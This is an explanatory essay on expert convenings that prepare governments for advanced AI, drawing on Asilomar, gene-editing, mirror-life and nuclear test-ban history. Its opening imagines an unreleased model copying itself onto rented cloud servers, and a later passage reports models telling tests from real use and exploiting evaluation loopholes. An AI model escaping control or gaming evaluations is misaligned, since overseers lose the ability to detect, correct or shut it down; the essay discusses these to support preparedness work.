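# International expert convenings to prepare governments for advanced AI, and the historical record of such efforts

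## What is a pre-emptive expert convening, and what is a gap in preparedness?

An expert convening is a meeting or series of meetings at which specialists advise governments or a profession on a defined question. It is pre-emptive when it takes place before the main harm has occurred and before there are rules and institutions to deal with it. Scientists and governments have held such convenings on gene research, nuclear tests, the ozone layer, pandemics, asteroid impacts and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

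Suppose a company is testing an unreleased AI model, and the model copies itself from the company's systems onto computers rented from a cloud provider. The provider's night staff notice and call a ministry. The official who answers has no power to order the machines shut down, no engineers who could identify which ones to shut down, and no list of whom to call next. The phone call is invented, but Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) present the escape to governments as an example in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They argue that governments can find out, just by imagining it, who would detect the model if it escaped today, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would need. They found that in Britain, no named body is responsible for working out across departments what the state must be able to do in an AI crisis.

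The official on the phone has run into a gap in preparedness, which is a task that some institution would have to perform in a foreseeable situation but that no institution has the authority, knowledge, staff or agreements to perform.

General-purpose AI systems can each do many kinds of task, and frontier AI means the most capable of these systems at a given time. In late 2026, governments are concerned about preparedness for frontier AI. In November, Carey (2026) reported in *GAO* that testers at the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, had obtained plans for mass-casualty and grid attacks from four major chatbots. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently come together behind the principle that humans always retain control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need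 to draw a line in the sand* (2026). China's top authorities have also called for the country to prepare for emergencies caused by AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

### Five forms of convening

The convener is the body that calls the experts together, sets their question and receives their findings. The choice of convener largely determines what the experts can deliver and who has to take notice.

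| Form | Who calls it | What it delivers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting called by scientists | Researchers in the field, or their academy | A statement, a pause in some line of work, or rules of practice | Those who agree to it, until a funder or regulator adopts it |
| Commission | A government, parliament or international organisation, for a fixed term | A report with recommendations | Nobody, though the body that appointed it usually owes a reply |
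| Standing scientific assessment | Several governments together | Repeated reviews of what experts know, dispute and do not know | Nobody |
| Technical group named by governments | States that are considering a common rule or treaty | Designs, methods and trial results for negotiators | Nobody, until states write its work into an agreement |
| Preparedness review or exercise | A ministry, an auditor or an international organisation | An account of what officials could and could not do | The body under review, as far as its superiors insist |

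Scientists who meet on their own initiative can restrict their own work immediately, by stopping an experiment for example, but they have little control over anyone else. Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang, for example, joined AI experts from other countries in September 2024 in asking governments to create bodies that would prepare for AI emergencies. Such a request has no effect until a government acts on it.

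A standing assessment has government backing from the start. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* under a mandate from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel that advised them. The writers kept full discretion over the text and made no specific policy recommendations. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI is another standing assessment body. Members of a technical group have closer ties to government, because their governments have chosen them and usually instruct them. Ministers are more likely to accept what they agree, but they can work only on what their governments include in the mandate.

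Unlike the rest, reviews and exercises examine how the state itself would perform. In 2026 Britain's National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities and for the first time included a red team, a group whose job is to challenge the findings. A tabletop exercise is a smaller effort in which officials talk through an invented emergency to see what they could and could not do. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a paper on applying a safety engineering method to AI, proposes that AI companies give governments their own worked-out accident scenarios to use in such exercises.

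### Five kinds of gap

**Knowledge.** A government that relies on pre-release tests has a knowledge gap once those tests no longer show what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until after the model is released.

**Legal authority.** In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled an amendment to a British cyber security bill that would let the state intervene when a model malfunctions. He argued that ministers lacked clear statutory power to order an emergency shutdown. The government rejected the amendment, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). Its spokesperson said that blocking access to models in Britain would not prevent anyone from developing or misusing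 them elsewhere. This argument is strong for models running abroad but much weaker for an escaped copy in a British data centre.

**Capacity.** California's SB-53 has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reporting achieves little unless the recipient can trace the cause, contain the damage and repair it. An office that has the authority to receive reports but no investigators lacks this capacity.

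A gap in **coordination** can leave one country exposed even when another has the powers and staff to act. In 2026 the US government used an export-control order to make Anthropic, an American AI developer, suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not distinguish American users from foreign ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Britain lost access without warning, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* recounts.

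A gap in **decision procedure** is a lack of clear rules on who can invoke emergency powers, on what evidence, and when the powers lapse. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observes that many US state emergency laws were written with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. Those laws define a disaster broadly, and many then let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer property. They grant ample authority but have no objective test for when an AI incident counts as a disaster, so the institute wants verifiable findings to be required before any declaration. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds proposals for shutdown powers just as unclear about who would use them, on what, and when.

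People can agree that a power is missing and still disagree that its absence is a gap, as the British refusal shows. To establish that it is a gap, someone has to argue that the situation is foreseeable and that performing the task would help.

The gaps also interact. In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues judged whether each of 13 government capabilities, such as containing a deployed model or mobilising institutions, would be indispensable in a range of hypothetical crises. In some scenarios where humans lose control of an AI system, they judged 12 of the 13 to be indispensable at the same time. If that is right, a government that closes half its gaps may be little better prepared. The ratings are weak evidence, though, because the team made them itself, no capability had more than two ratings, and 52 others on the list had none.

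### The evidence dilemma

A government that acts early, on thin evidence, can entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence can leave society open to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 also describes it.

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a "dilemma of control". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that while a technology is young enough to control, nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, and by the time the consequences are plain, control has become costly and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that young technologies are still changing, and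 that their effects show only once firms have built them into products, scaled them up and made them part of the economy. By then, a great many people depend on them.

The two dilemmas differ in why acting late is a problem. In Collingridge's, the technology is entrenched by the time its harm is visible, so acting is harder but still possible. In the AI version, the harm may also occur before there is evidence of it, and then there may be little left to correct.

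Collingridge also offered remedies, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected. He wanted societies to choose technologies whose errors they can find and correct, keep several options open, make performance less sensitive to mistakes, and reduce experts' dogmatism. Genus and Stirling add that, even when operational knowledge of a new technology is missing, some of the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may be about a class of similar decisions, which is the best reason to study past convenings before calling new ones.

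Preparedness eases the dilemma somewhat because it requires less evidence than regulation does. A government needs some idea of how likely a harm is before it restricts a technology, but it needs only a plausible scenario to check whether anyone could order a rented server shut off. Mengesha and colleagues argue at length that, although experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when advanced AI will arrive, one can still define what a government would have to be able to do across many different futures. They concede that their method does not specify when to pay for an ability that may never be needed. It therefore doesn't settle when to hold a convening either. Whoever chooses the scenarios also determines which gaps can be found.

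### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

A correct finding can still have no influence. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) and the longer working paper that preceded it, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), attribute this to three judgements that users make about expert advice. Salience is whether the advice bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time for it. Credibility is whether the user finds it scientifically sound; people who cannot check the science judge it by who took part and how. Legitimacy is whether the user considers the process unbiased and fair to the views and interests at stake.

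Cash and colleagues argue that advice must be sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate to every audience that matters. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was not salient enough. Its intended readers, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions its scientists had chosen. In the early years of the UN's climate panel, participants from developing countries questioned its legitimacy because so few of their own scientists were involved.

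Improving one of salience, credibility and legitimacy can weaken another. If officials help set the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has distorted the science. Excluding officials protects credibility, but the experts may then answer a question nobody in government has asked. Including more countries makes the process fairer, but it can shift the topic away from the problem of the ministry that wanted advice. The *International AI Safety Report* shows one way to balance the three. National nominees comment on the report, which helps legitimacy, while independent authors decide what it says, which helps credibility. The report recommends no policies, which makes it less salient to an official who wants to know which office should act on an escaped model.

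The trade-offs can sometimes be avoided. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state managers who draw on a shrinking aquifer told modellers what they wanted to know, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal scientists built the model under peer review, and local technicians supplied the well data. A district manager and a county adviser, each answerable to several of the parties, carried messages between them. Cash and colleagues judge that this arrangement, which developed from the 1970s onward, reached the threshold on all three counts. Several water districts in Texas had no such links. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to regulate pumping but lacked the information to persuade their voters.

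These case studies come from water, fisheries, farming and climate forecasting, and the researchers say they have found no formula for the balance. Nebraska also had decades to act and users who could see the water level falling, while a convening on frontier AI is likely to have neither.

### From a finding to a tested ability

For a convening to change how an emergency turns out, five things have to happen in order. First, the experts make a finding, for instance that no one can order a cloud provider to shut down an escaped model. Second, someone with power accepts the finding. Third, a government assigns responsibility to a named office. Fourth, it gives that office money, staff and legal powers. Fifth, the office shows in an exercise or a real incident that it can do the job.

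Salience, credibility and legitimacy mainly affect the second link, acceptance. The later obstacles are budgets, statutes and rival departments, and good science does little to overcome them. The chain can break at any link. The British shutdown power failed at acceptance, because the government heard the argument and rejected it. The American chatbot tests had produced a finding by November 2026, but so far the only response has been a senator's plan for a hearing in January. The state reporting laws go further by assigning someone to receive reports, but Mengesha and colleagues find that the laws don't specify the rest of the state's role.

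Even the last link in this chain is limited evidence of preparedness, because an exercise tests only the emergency its designers imagined. It is still a far more demanding standard than the number of reports published or recommendations accepted. The historical cases, beginning with the gene scientists, should be judged by how far along the chain each one got.

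## Did early meetings of gene scientists change what governments did?

On 27 February 1975 a conference of molecular biologists voted for safety rules on a new kind of gene experiment. The next day a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most such research, adopted those rules for federally supported laboratories. Biologists tried again in 2015 with inherited gene editing and from 2024 with mirror-image life, but no funder or regulator with comparable power took up their proposals either time.

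### A letter and a pause

The experiments used recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that her instructor telephoned Berg and insisted that the work stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he postponed the experiment after consulting other scientists. In 1973, after other laboratories had joined DNA from different sources and copied it in bacteria, participants at a conference in New Hampshire asked the National Academy of Sciences for guidance, and the Academy turned to Berg.

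His committee answered with a one-page letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The members asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that linked animal virus DNA to DNA able to copy itself in bacteria. They urged caution with a wider group of experiments on animal DNA. They also asked the NIH director to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

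The request was narrow, and the planned meeting set a date for reviewing it. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both say that scientists universally observed the pause. No inspectors were checking, so the claim rests largely on what scientists knew of each other's work. There is some evidence that the pause required sacrifices. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, gave up experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits.

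Europeans were more suspicious. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that some feared the Americans had got the first interesting results and were now keeping everyone else out. But the letter prompted at least one European government to act quickly. By 27 July, a day after the letter was published, Britain had an expert working party under Eric Ashby, which published its report in January 1975, before the international meeting began.

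### The meeting at Asilomar

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, written for the Academy by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Berg settled the final invitation list himself. No organisation had an official delegate.

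For most of three days the scientists presented experiments and argued about how dangerous they were. Fredrickson, who later issued the guidelines as NIH director, describes the sessions in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). When one panel proposed strict rules for work with bacteria, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which of its members had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They had to admit that probably none of them had enough.

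On the third evening at Asilomar, a group of lawyers described what might happen if the scientists could not agree. One explained negligence and strict liability, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over the scientists' laboratories. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves, so the prospect of outside regulation contributed to their decision to regulate themselves.

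The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants debated it section by section on the last morning. Just before lunch, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole text. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. Stanley Cohen, another signatory, protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. An overwhelming majority approved the text, but it was provisional and the organisers still had to redraft it.

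The final version, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, said that most research could resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. It set out four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
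| Low | New organisms that seem unlikely to be much more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Work that may produce an agent with significant potential to cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, negative air pressure, organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work whose product could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms |

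The weakened organisms were the meeting's main new idea. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist, argued for using bacteria and viruses that would die if they escaped, so that safety would depend less on physical barriers and careful lab practice. A few kinds of experiment remained off limits, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. The organisers called all the risk ratings interim and wanted annual meetings to raise or lower them.

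### From a vote to federal guidelines

The advisory committee that the Berg letter had requested first met on 28 February and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. On 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (1976) announced full guidelines that would govern its own laboratories, grantees and contractors from that day. The guidelines combined four levels of physical containment with three of biological containment. At the second biological level, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. At the third, researchers had to confirm that the strain was weak by feeding it to animals.

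NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies supporting the research also adopted them, and that most companies chose to comply. Companies had no legal duty to do so, because none of the many federal bills on the subject became law. Fredrickson preferred this because, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he thought local and national legislation would smother the research under conflicting or inflexible restrictions. Britain went further than the United States and eventually put a statutory regulator in charge of the field.

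The rules were strict at first, and NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978. By then, scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become a dangerous gut pathogen. European molecular biologists also pressed for looser American rules. Their new laboratory in Heidelberg had built a high-containment facility, which the relaxation soon made obsolete. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and millions had been done with no documented hazard to public health.

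This record is good evidence that a government can start with strict rules and loosen them as it learns, but weaker evidence that the rules would have contained a dangerous organism, since none of the feared organisms appeared. On the chain from a finding to a tested ability, the gene scientists reached at least the fourth link, an office with rules and a means of enforcing them.

### Why laboratories complied, and when they stopped

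Few laboratories could do these experiments in 1974, and the people who ran them met several times a year. A scientist gained little from a forbidden experiment without publishing it, and publishing it would have revealed the violation. NIH funded the vast majority of the projects, so anyone who ignored its guidelines risked losing grants for the rest of their career. Laboratory staff would also have been the first people infected in an accident.

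Yi shows that financial interests were already emerging, although historians often say that nobody had much money at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, on behalf of Cohen and Herbert Boyer, four months after both had signed the letter asking others to hold back. Berg knew of the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety discussions. Most people at Asilomar had not heard of it. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH guidelines appeared.

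In early 1977 a research group at the University of California, San Francisco was racing others to clone the insulin gene, and one of its members used a carrier molecule that NIH had approved but not yet certified. The group discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones until March, and eventually destroyed them. The breach became known through a rumour and a reporter's phone call. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech avoided the strictest containment by making its genes artificially, since the guidelines mainly covered natural DNA.

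This was the closest the system came to a real test. Nobody was hurt, but a laboratory that depended on the funder's goodwill breached the guidelines within a year of their release, once there was commercial competition.

### What the organisers left out

Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who wrote one of the first histories of the controversy, noted that David Baltimore told participants at the opening of the conference to leave aside two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of the new techniques. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer but decided against it. Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research. Science for the People, an activist group that included several molecular biologists, sent an open letter saying that the profession could not regulate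 itself wisely without the public. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

Later critics have been more concerned with Asilomar's reputation as a model. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued that when scientists define a problem as laboratory safety, they also decide which objections will count. Questions that the scientists at Asilomar set aside, such as the release of modified crops, later became bitter public disputes. Hurlbut has also objected to the lesson scientists tend to draw from Asilomar, that experts identify the real risks and law and the public follow.

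Berg and Singer reply that the choice of agenda was deliberate. They say that time was short, the risk to public health was urgent, and it was premature to debate applications that were speculative and certainly not imminent. The programme did include a session on law and ethics, although its speakers were lawyers.

The reply holds up for human genetic engineering, which took another four decades to become practical. It does less to justify leaving out weapons. States did at least have an agreement on weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, five of whose scientists had been at Asilomar, secretly ran a large weapons programme in breach of it. Excluding the public looks worst in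 hindsight. Within two years city councils and Congress were debating their own limits on the research, and scientists spent years defending a process in which few other people had had a say. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the advice was salient and credible to NIH but not legitimate to much of the public.

In February 2025 about 300 people returned to the same conference centre for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. Ethicists, social scientists and security specialists joined biologists, and the agenda included biological weapons and artificial intelligence. Members of this wider group wrote separate short appeals, which they called entreaties, rather than anything like the 1975 rules, and no funder was ready to adopt them immediately.

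### Inherited gene editing

Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that, without clear medical benefit and absolute assurance of safety, nobody should even consider altering the genes that people pass on to their children. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which came into use from 2012, made such changes to eggs, sperm and embryos far easier. In January 2015 Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, gathered a small group in Napa, California, that again included Berg and Baltimore. *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering and germline gene modification*, the group's article in *Science*, strongly discouraged any attempt to make such changes in clinical practice, even in countries where the law might permit it, while scientists and governments discussed the implications.

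That December the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held an international summit in Washington. The organising committee, which Baltimore chaired, said it would be irresponsible to go ahead with clinical use until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the proposed use. Even then, the committee said, it should happen only under proper regulatory oversight.

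The committee did not say who would determine that a consensus existed. It also did not name anyone who could receive a scientist's report of a colleague's plans or who had the authority to stop them. National regulators were supposed to do that, and some were poorly equipped for it. China's ministry rules had forbidden the practice since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty.

In November 2018, just before the second international summit, held in Hong Kong, the Shenzhen researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. At the summit he defended his work. Several scientists abroad had known something of his plans, and some had tried to dissuade him, but there was no agreed channel for raising an alarm. Baltimore told the summit that the scientific community had failed to regulate itself.

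In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, a charge that fitted the case only loosely. China then amended its criminal code, and since March 2021 implanting edited or cloned human embryos has been punishable by up to seven years in prison. In 2021 an expert committee of the World Health Organization recommended an international registry of gene-editing trials and a way to report illicit research. The United States has relied since December 2015 on a clause in its annual budget law that prevents the drug regulator from considering trials that involve edited embryos. Members of Congress had drafted the clause months before the Washington summit, so the summit deserves little credit for it.

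In 1974 Berg asked scientists to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments. He seems to have concluded later that governments needed to act. In March 2019 he joined a call in *Nature* for governments to pledge not to allow any clinical use of human germline editing for a fixed period.

### Mirror-image life

Mirror-image organisms would consist of molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science*, that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article. The scientists thought such bacteria were at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create them or fund attempts to do so unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. They supported continued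 research on individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as medicines.

Some of the authors had been working towards the mirror cells they now opposed. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist in Minnesota, had received public money to explore making one and gave the project up. As with Berg, the warning was more persuasive because it came from people who stood to lose by it.

Scientists discussed mirror bacteria at the Asilomar anniversary, then at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and the University of Manchester in September. By then the hard question was how much of the research leading up to mirror bacteria should stop, along with the final step of making them. A rule against making them would disrupt almost no research today, but a rule against the earlier work would affect laboratories with other aims. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* noted that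 countries still had no agreed plan for the risk. Restraint depended mainly on researchers' promises and individual funders' choices.

These researchers have had a better start than those at Napa. The experiment needs many specialists and a lot of money, there is no product to sell, and no patient is asking for it. But no single funder's rules would reach everyone, and researchers can't learn through cautious experiments, as they could after 1975, because making the organism would itself create the hazard.

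### Could AI developers bind themselves?

Self-restraint worked in 1974 partly because few people could do the experiments, and they could see what the others were doing. Only a small number of companies can train frontier AI models, but they see much less of one another's work. Gene scientists had to publish to get credit for their results, while a company can use a new model internally for months without telling its rivals. And once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with enough computers can run or modify it.

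Funding is a bigger difference. NIH could make a voluntary rule compulsory for most of the field by attaching it to grants. Frontier developers get their money from investors and customers, and no public funder has comparable influence over them. The closest equivalents may be the few suppliers of advanced chips and large data centres, but they profit when developers buy more, so a government would probably have to compel them to act, or use its own buying power.

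The gene scientists paused their work before a commercial race began, and one laboratory broke the rules soon after it did. AI developers are already in such a race. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands signed, but no leading developer paused in response. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses, and its competitors may gain. An agreement between companies would spread the losses, but rivals who agree to hold back a product may break competition law.

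Another factor, the **threat of outside regulation**, is within a government's control. Lawyers made this threat vivid at Asilomar. Developers have more reason to agree on their own rules if they expect worse ones from a legislature or heavy damages from a court. The reporting laws in California and New York add a little of this pressure, while Britain's refusal to take a shutdown power removes some.

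Scientists also accepted the 1975 rules because the rules applied to defined experiments and could be loosened, as NIH did when evidence came in. AI companies have borrowed part of this design. In 2023 Anthropic published a scale of AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used for dangerous pathogens, with stronger precautions for more capable models. But a company can rewrite its own levels, which laboratories could not do with NIH's rules. The evidence needed to justify loosening rules is also harder to get for AI. Biologists could feed a weakened strain to animals and see whether it survived. AI developers have no equally direct check if, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

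## Can experts from rival states prepare an agreement before it is politically possible?

The gene scientists of 1975 had a funder that could quickly turn their advice into rules. Experts from rival states have no such body to report to. Each delegation answers to its own government, which can reject the result. Yet scientists from both sides of the Cold War worked for decades on how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, mostly while a full ban was not politically possible, and much of what they designed is in use today.

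### A plan from one side

In March 1946 the US State Department released the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a plan for controlling atomic energy. The consultants who wrote it, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, because the same uranium and plants can serve power stations or bombs. They proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants itself. If any country then started such a plant of its own, everyone would have a clear warning.

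In June the American envoy Bernard Baruch took a stricter version to the United Nations. It added punishments that no great power could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building a bomb, wanted a ban first and controls afterwards, and rejected the plan. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how this dispute over the order blocked any agreement until 1957.

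All the consultants were American, so nobody in Moscow had checked their argument or had any reason to defend it. Even Soviet co-authors might not have changed Stalin's mind.

### Geneva, 1958

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout was creating pressure for an agreement. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. A halt to testing looked like a manageable first step, but the American and Soviet governments disagreed about what scientists could contribute. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that technical experts could not solve a political problem and that talks among them would only cause delay. President Eisenhower refused to open political talks until scientists had agreed on a way to monitor a ban.

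In April 1958 Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev that technical studies were "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of attempts to monitor a comprehensive test ban treaty, explains that Moscow took this to mean a treaty would follow, while Washington meant only to find out whether one was feasible. Khrushchev agreed to the studies in May, and the misunderstanding showed in the delegations sent to Geneva. The Soviet team included a very senior diplomat, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

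At the Conference of Experts, from 1 July to 21 August, scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met with delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Their mandate was to study whether a control system could detect violations of a possible agreement to suspend nuclear tests, not whether governments should suspend them. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account the CIA later declassified, the Soviet side spent the first two days seeking a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. It then asked for a day's delay and dropped the demand.

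The experts agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal explosions in the lower atmosphere, and underwater sound would reveal those in the oceans. Only seismic waves, the vibrations that earthquakes also produce, reveal a deep underground test at a distance. The experts thought they could tell the two apart by the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the ground should move up first at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should make it move down first at some of them. They wanted a clear reading from at least five stations. They had evidence from only one fully contained underground nuclear test, an American shot called Rainier in September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT.

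The size of the network depended on the smallest explosion it had to detect. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise, and the conference settled on 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, with some 30 specialists at each post. This system would identify about 90 per cent of seismic events of five kilotons and above. The experts recommended on-site inspections for the remaining 20 to 100 events a year that might be explosions.

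Scoville counted three large Soviet concessions: flights over Soviet territory to collect air samples, with foreign observers on board; 15 to 20 control posts inside the country; and the principle of on-site inspection. Many of the Americans had arrived suspecting that the Soviet Union wanted a weak system so that it could go on testing in secret. The Americans Scoville spoke to left with a different view. But the conference did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event to be inspected, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

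### New data and the big hole

The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations from 31 October and a one-year pause in testing. All three nuclear powers hurried through more tests before that date, including some American ones underground. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that, based on the underground tests, the number of earthquakes that could be confused with an explosion of a given size might be ten to fifteen times what the experts had assumed. He said the detection network could be 90 per cent reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress that the network would leave 700 to 3,000 doubtful events a year.

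At about the same time, Albert Latter, a physicist at the research organisation RAND, presented a theory of muffled explosions. If a bomb went off in a big enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently, and the seismic signal might be as much as 300 times weaker. With a reduction that large, Barth notes, the network would miss a bomb with 20 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a test ban, had suggested the work. But Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a ban, also vouched for the theory, which made it hard to dismiss as a political manoeuvre. An American review panel thought a tenfold reduction in the signal was more realistic.

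Scientists from the three nuclear powers met again in November and December 1959 to go through the new evidence. The Soviet experts treated the 1958 report almost as a contract, and objected that the Americans had not used the seismographs it specified. The Americans replied that no existing instrument met the specification. Then the two sides drew different lines through the same measurements. The American formula for the magnitude *M* of the signal from an explosion of *Y* kilotons was

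*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

and the Soviet one was

*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

The Americans expected a one-kiloton explosion to have a magnitude of 3.65, and the Soviets expected 4.2. Because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, this difference led the Americans to estimate that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be stronger than a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets estimated 3,000. One cause of the difference in magnitude was that the Soviet seismologists left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion. The Earth's structure does weaken seismic waves at roughly those distances, so the choice had some scientific basis, but it also favoured their government's position.

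Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the American team included both supporters and opponents of a ban. He found no evidence in the transcripts that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had orders to disagree. The data were thin enough that honest people could read them in their side's favor. The group could not agree on a joint conclusion and attached three national statements to its report.

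Later research supported the 1958 conference's conclusions more than its critics' objections. The first-motion method proved very unreliable, but in the early 1960s seismologists discovered that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of similar size, which gave them a better way to tell the two apart. Romney had expected 100 to 500 doubtful events a year in the Soviet Union and China at the five-kiloton level, but by the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was close to zero. Muffling also proved much less practical than feared. Richards and Zavales calculate that the network Penney proposed would have been about ten times more sensitive than Washington said it needed in 1963.

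The experts had therefore been roughly right that monitoring could work, although they were wrong about the method. Nobody could have known that in 1959. The first new data led governments further from the truth, whereas governments that wait for better evidence usually assume it will bring them closer.

### What the experts still achieved

The conference led directly to a pause in testing that lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961. The dispute that followed also led the US government to increase its funding of seismology more than thirtyfold and set up about 125 standard seismic stations around the world.

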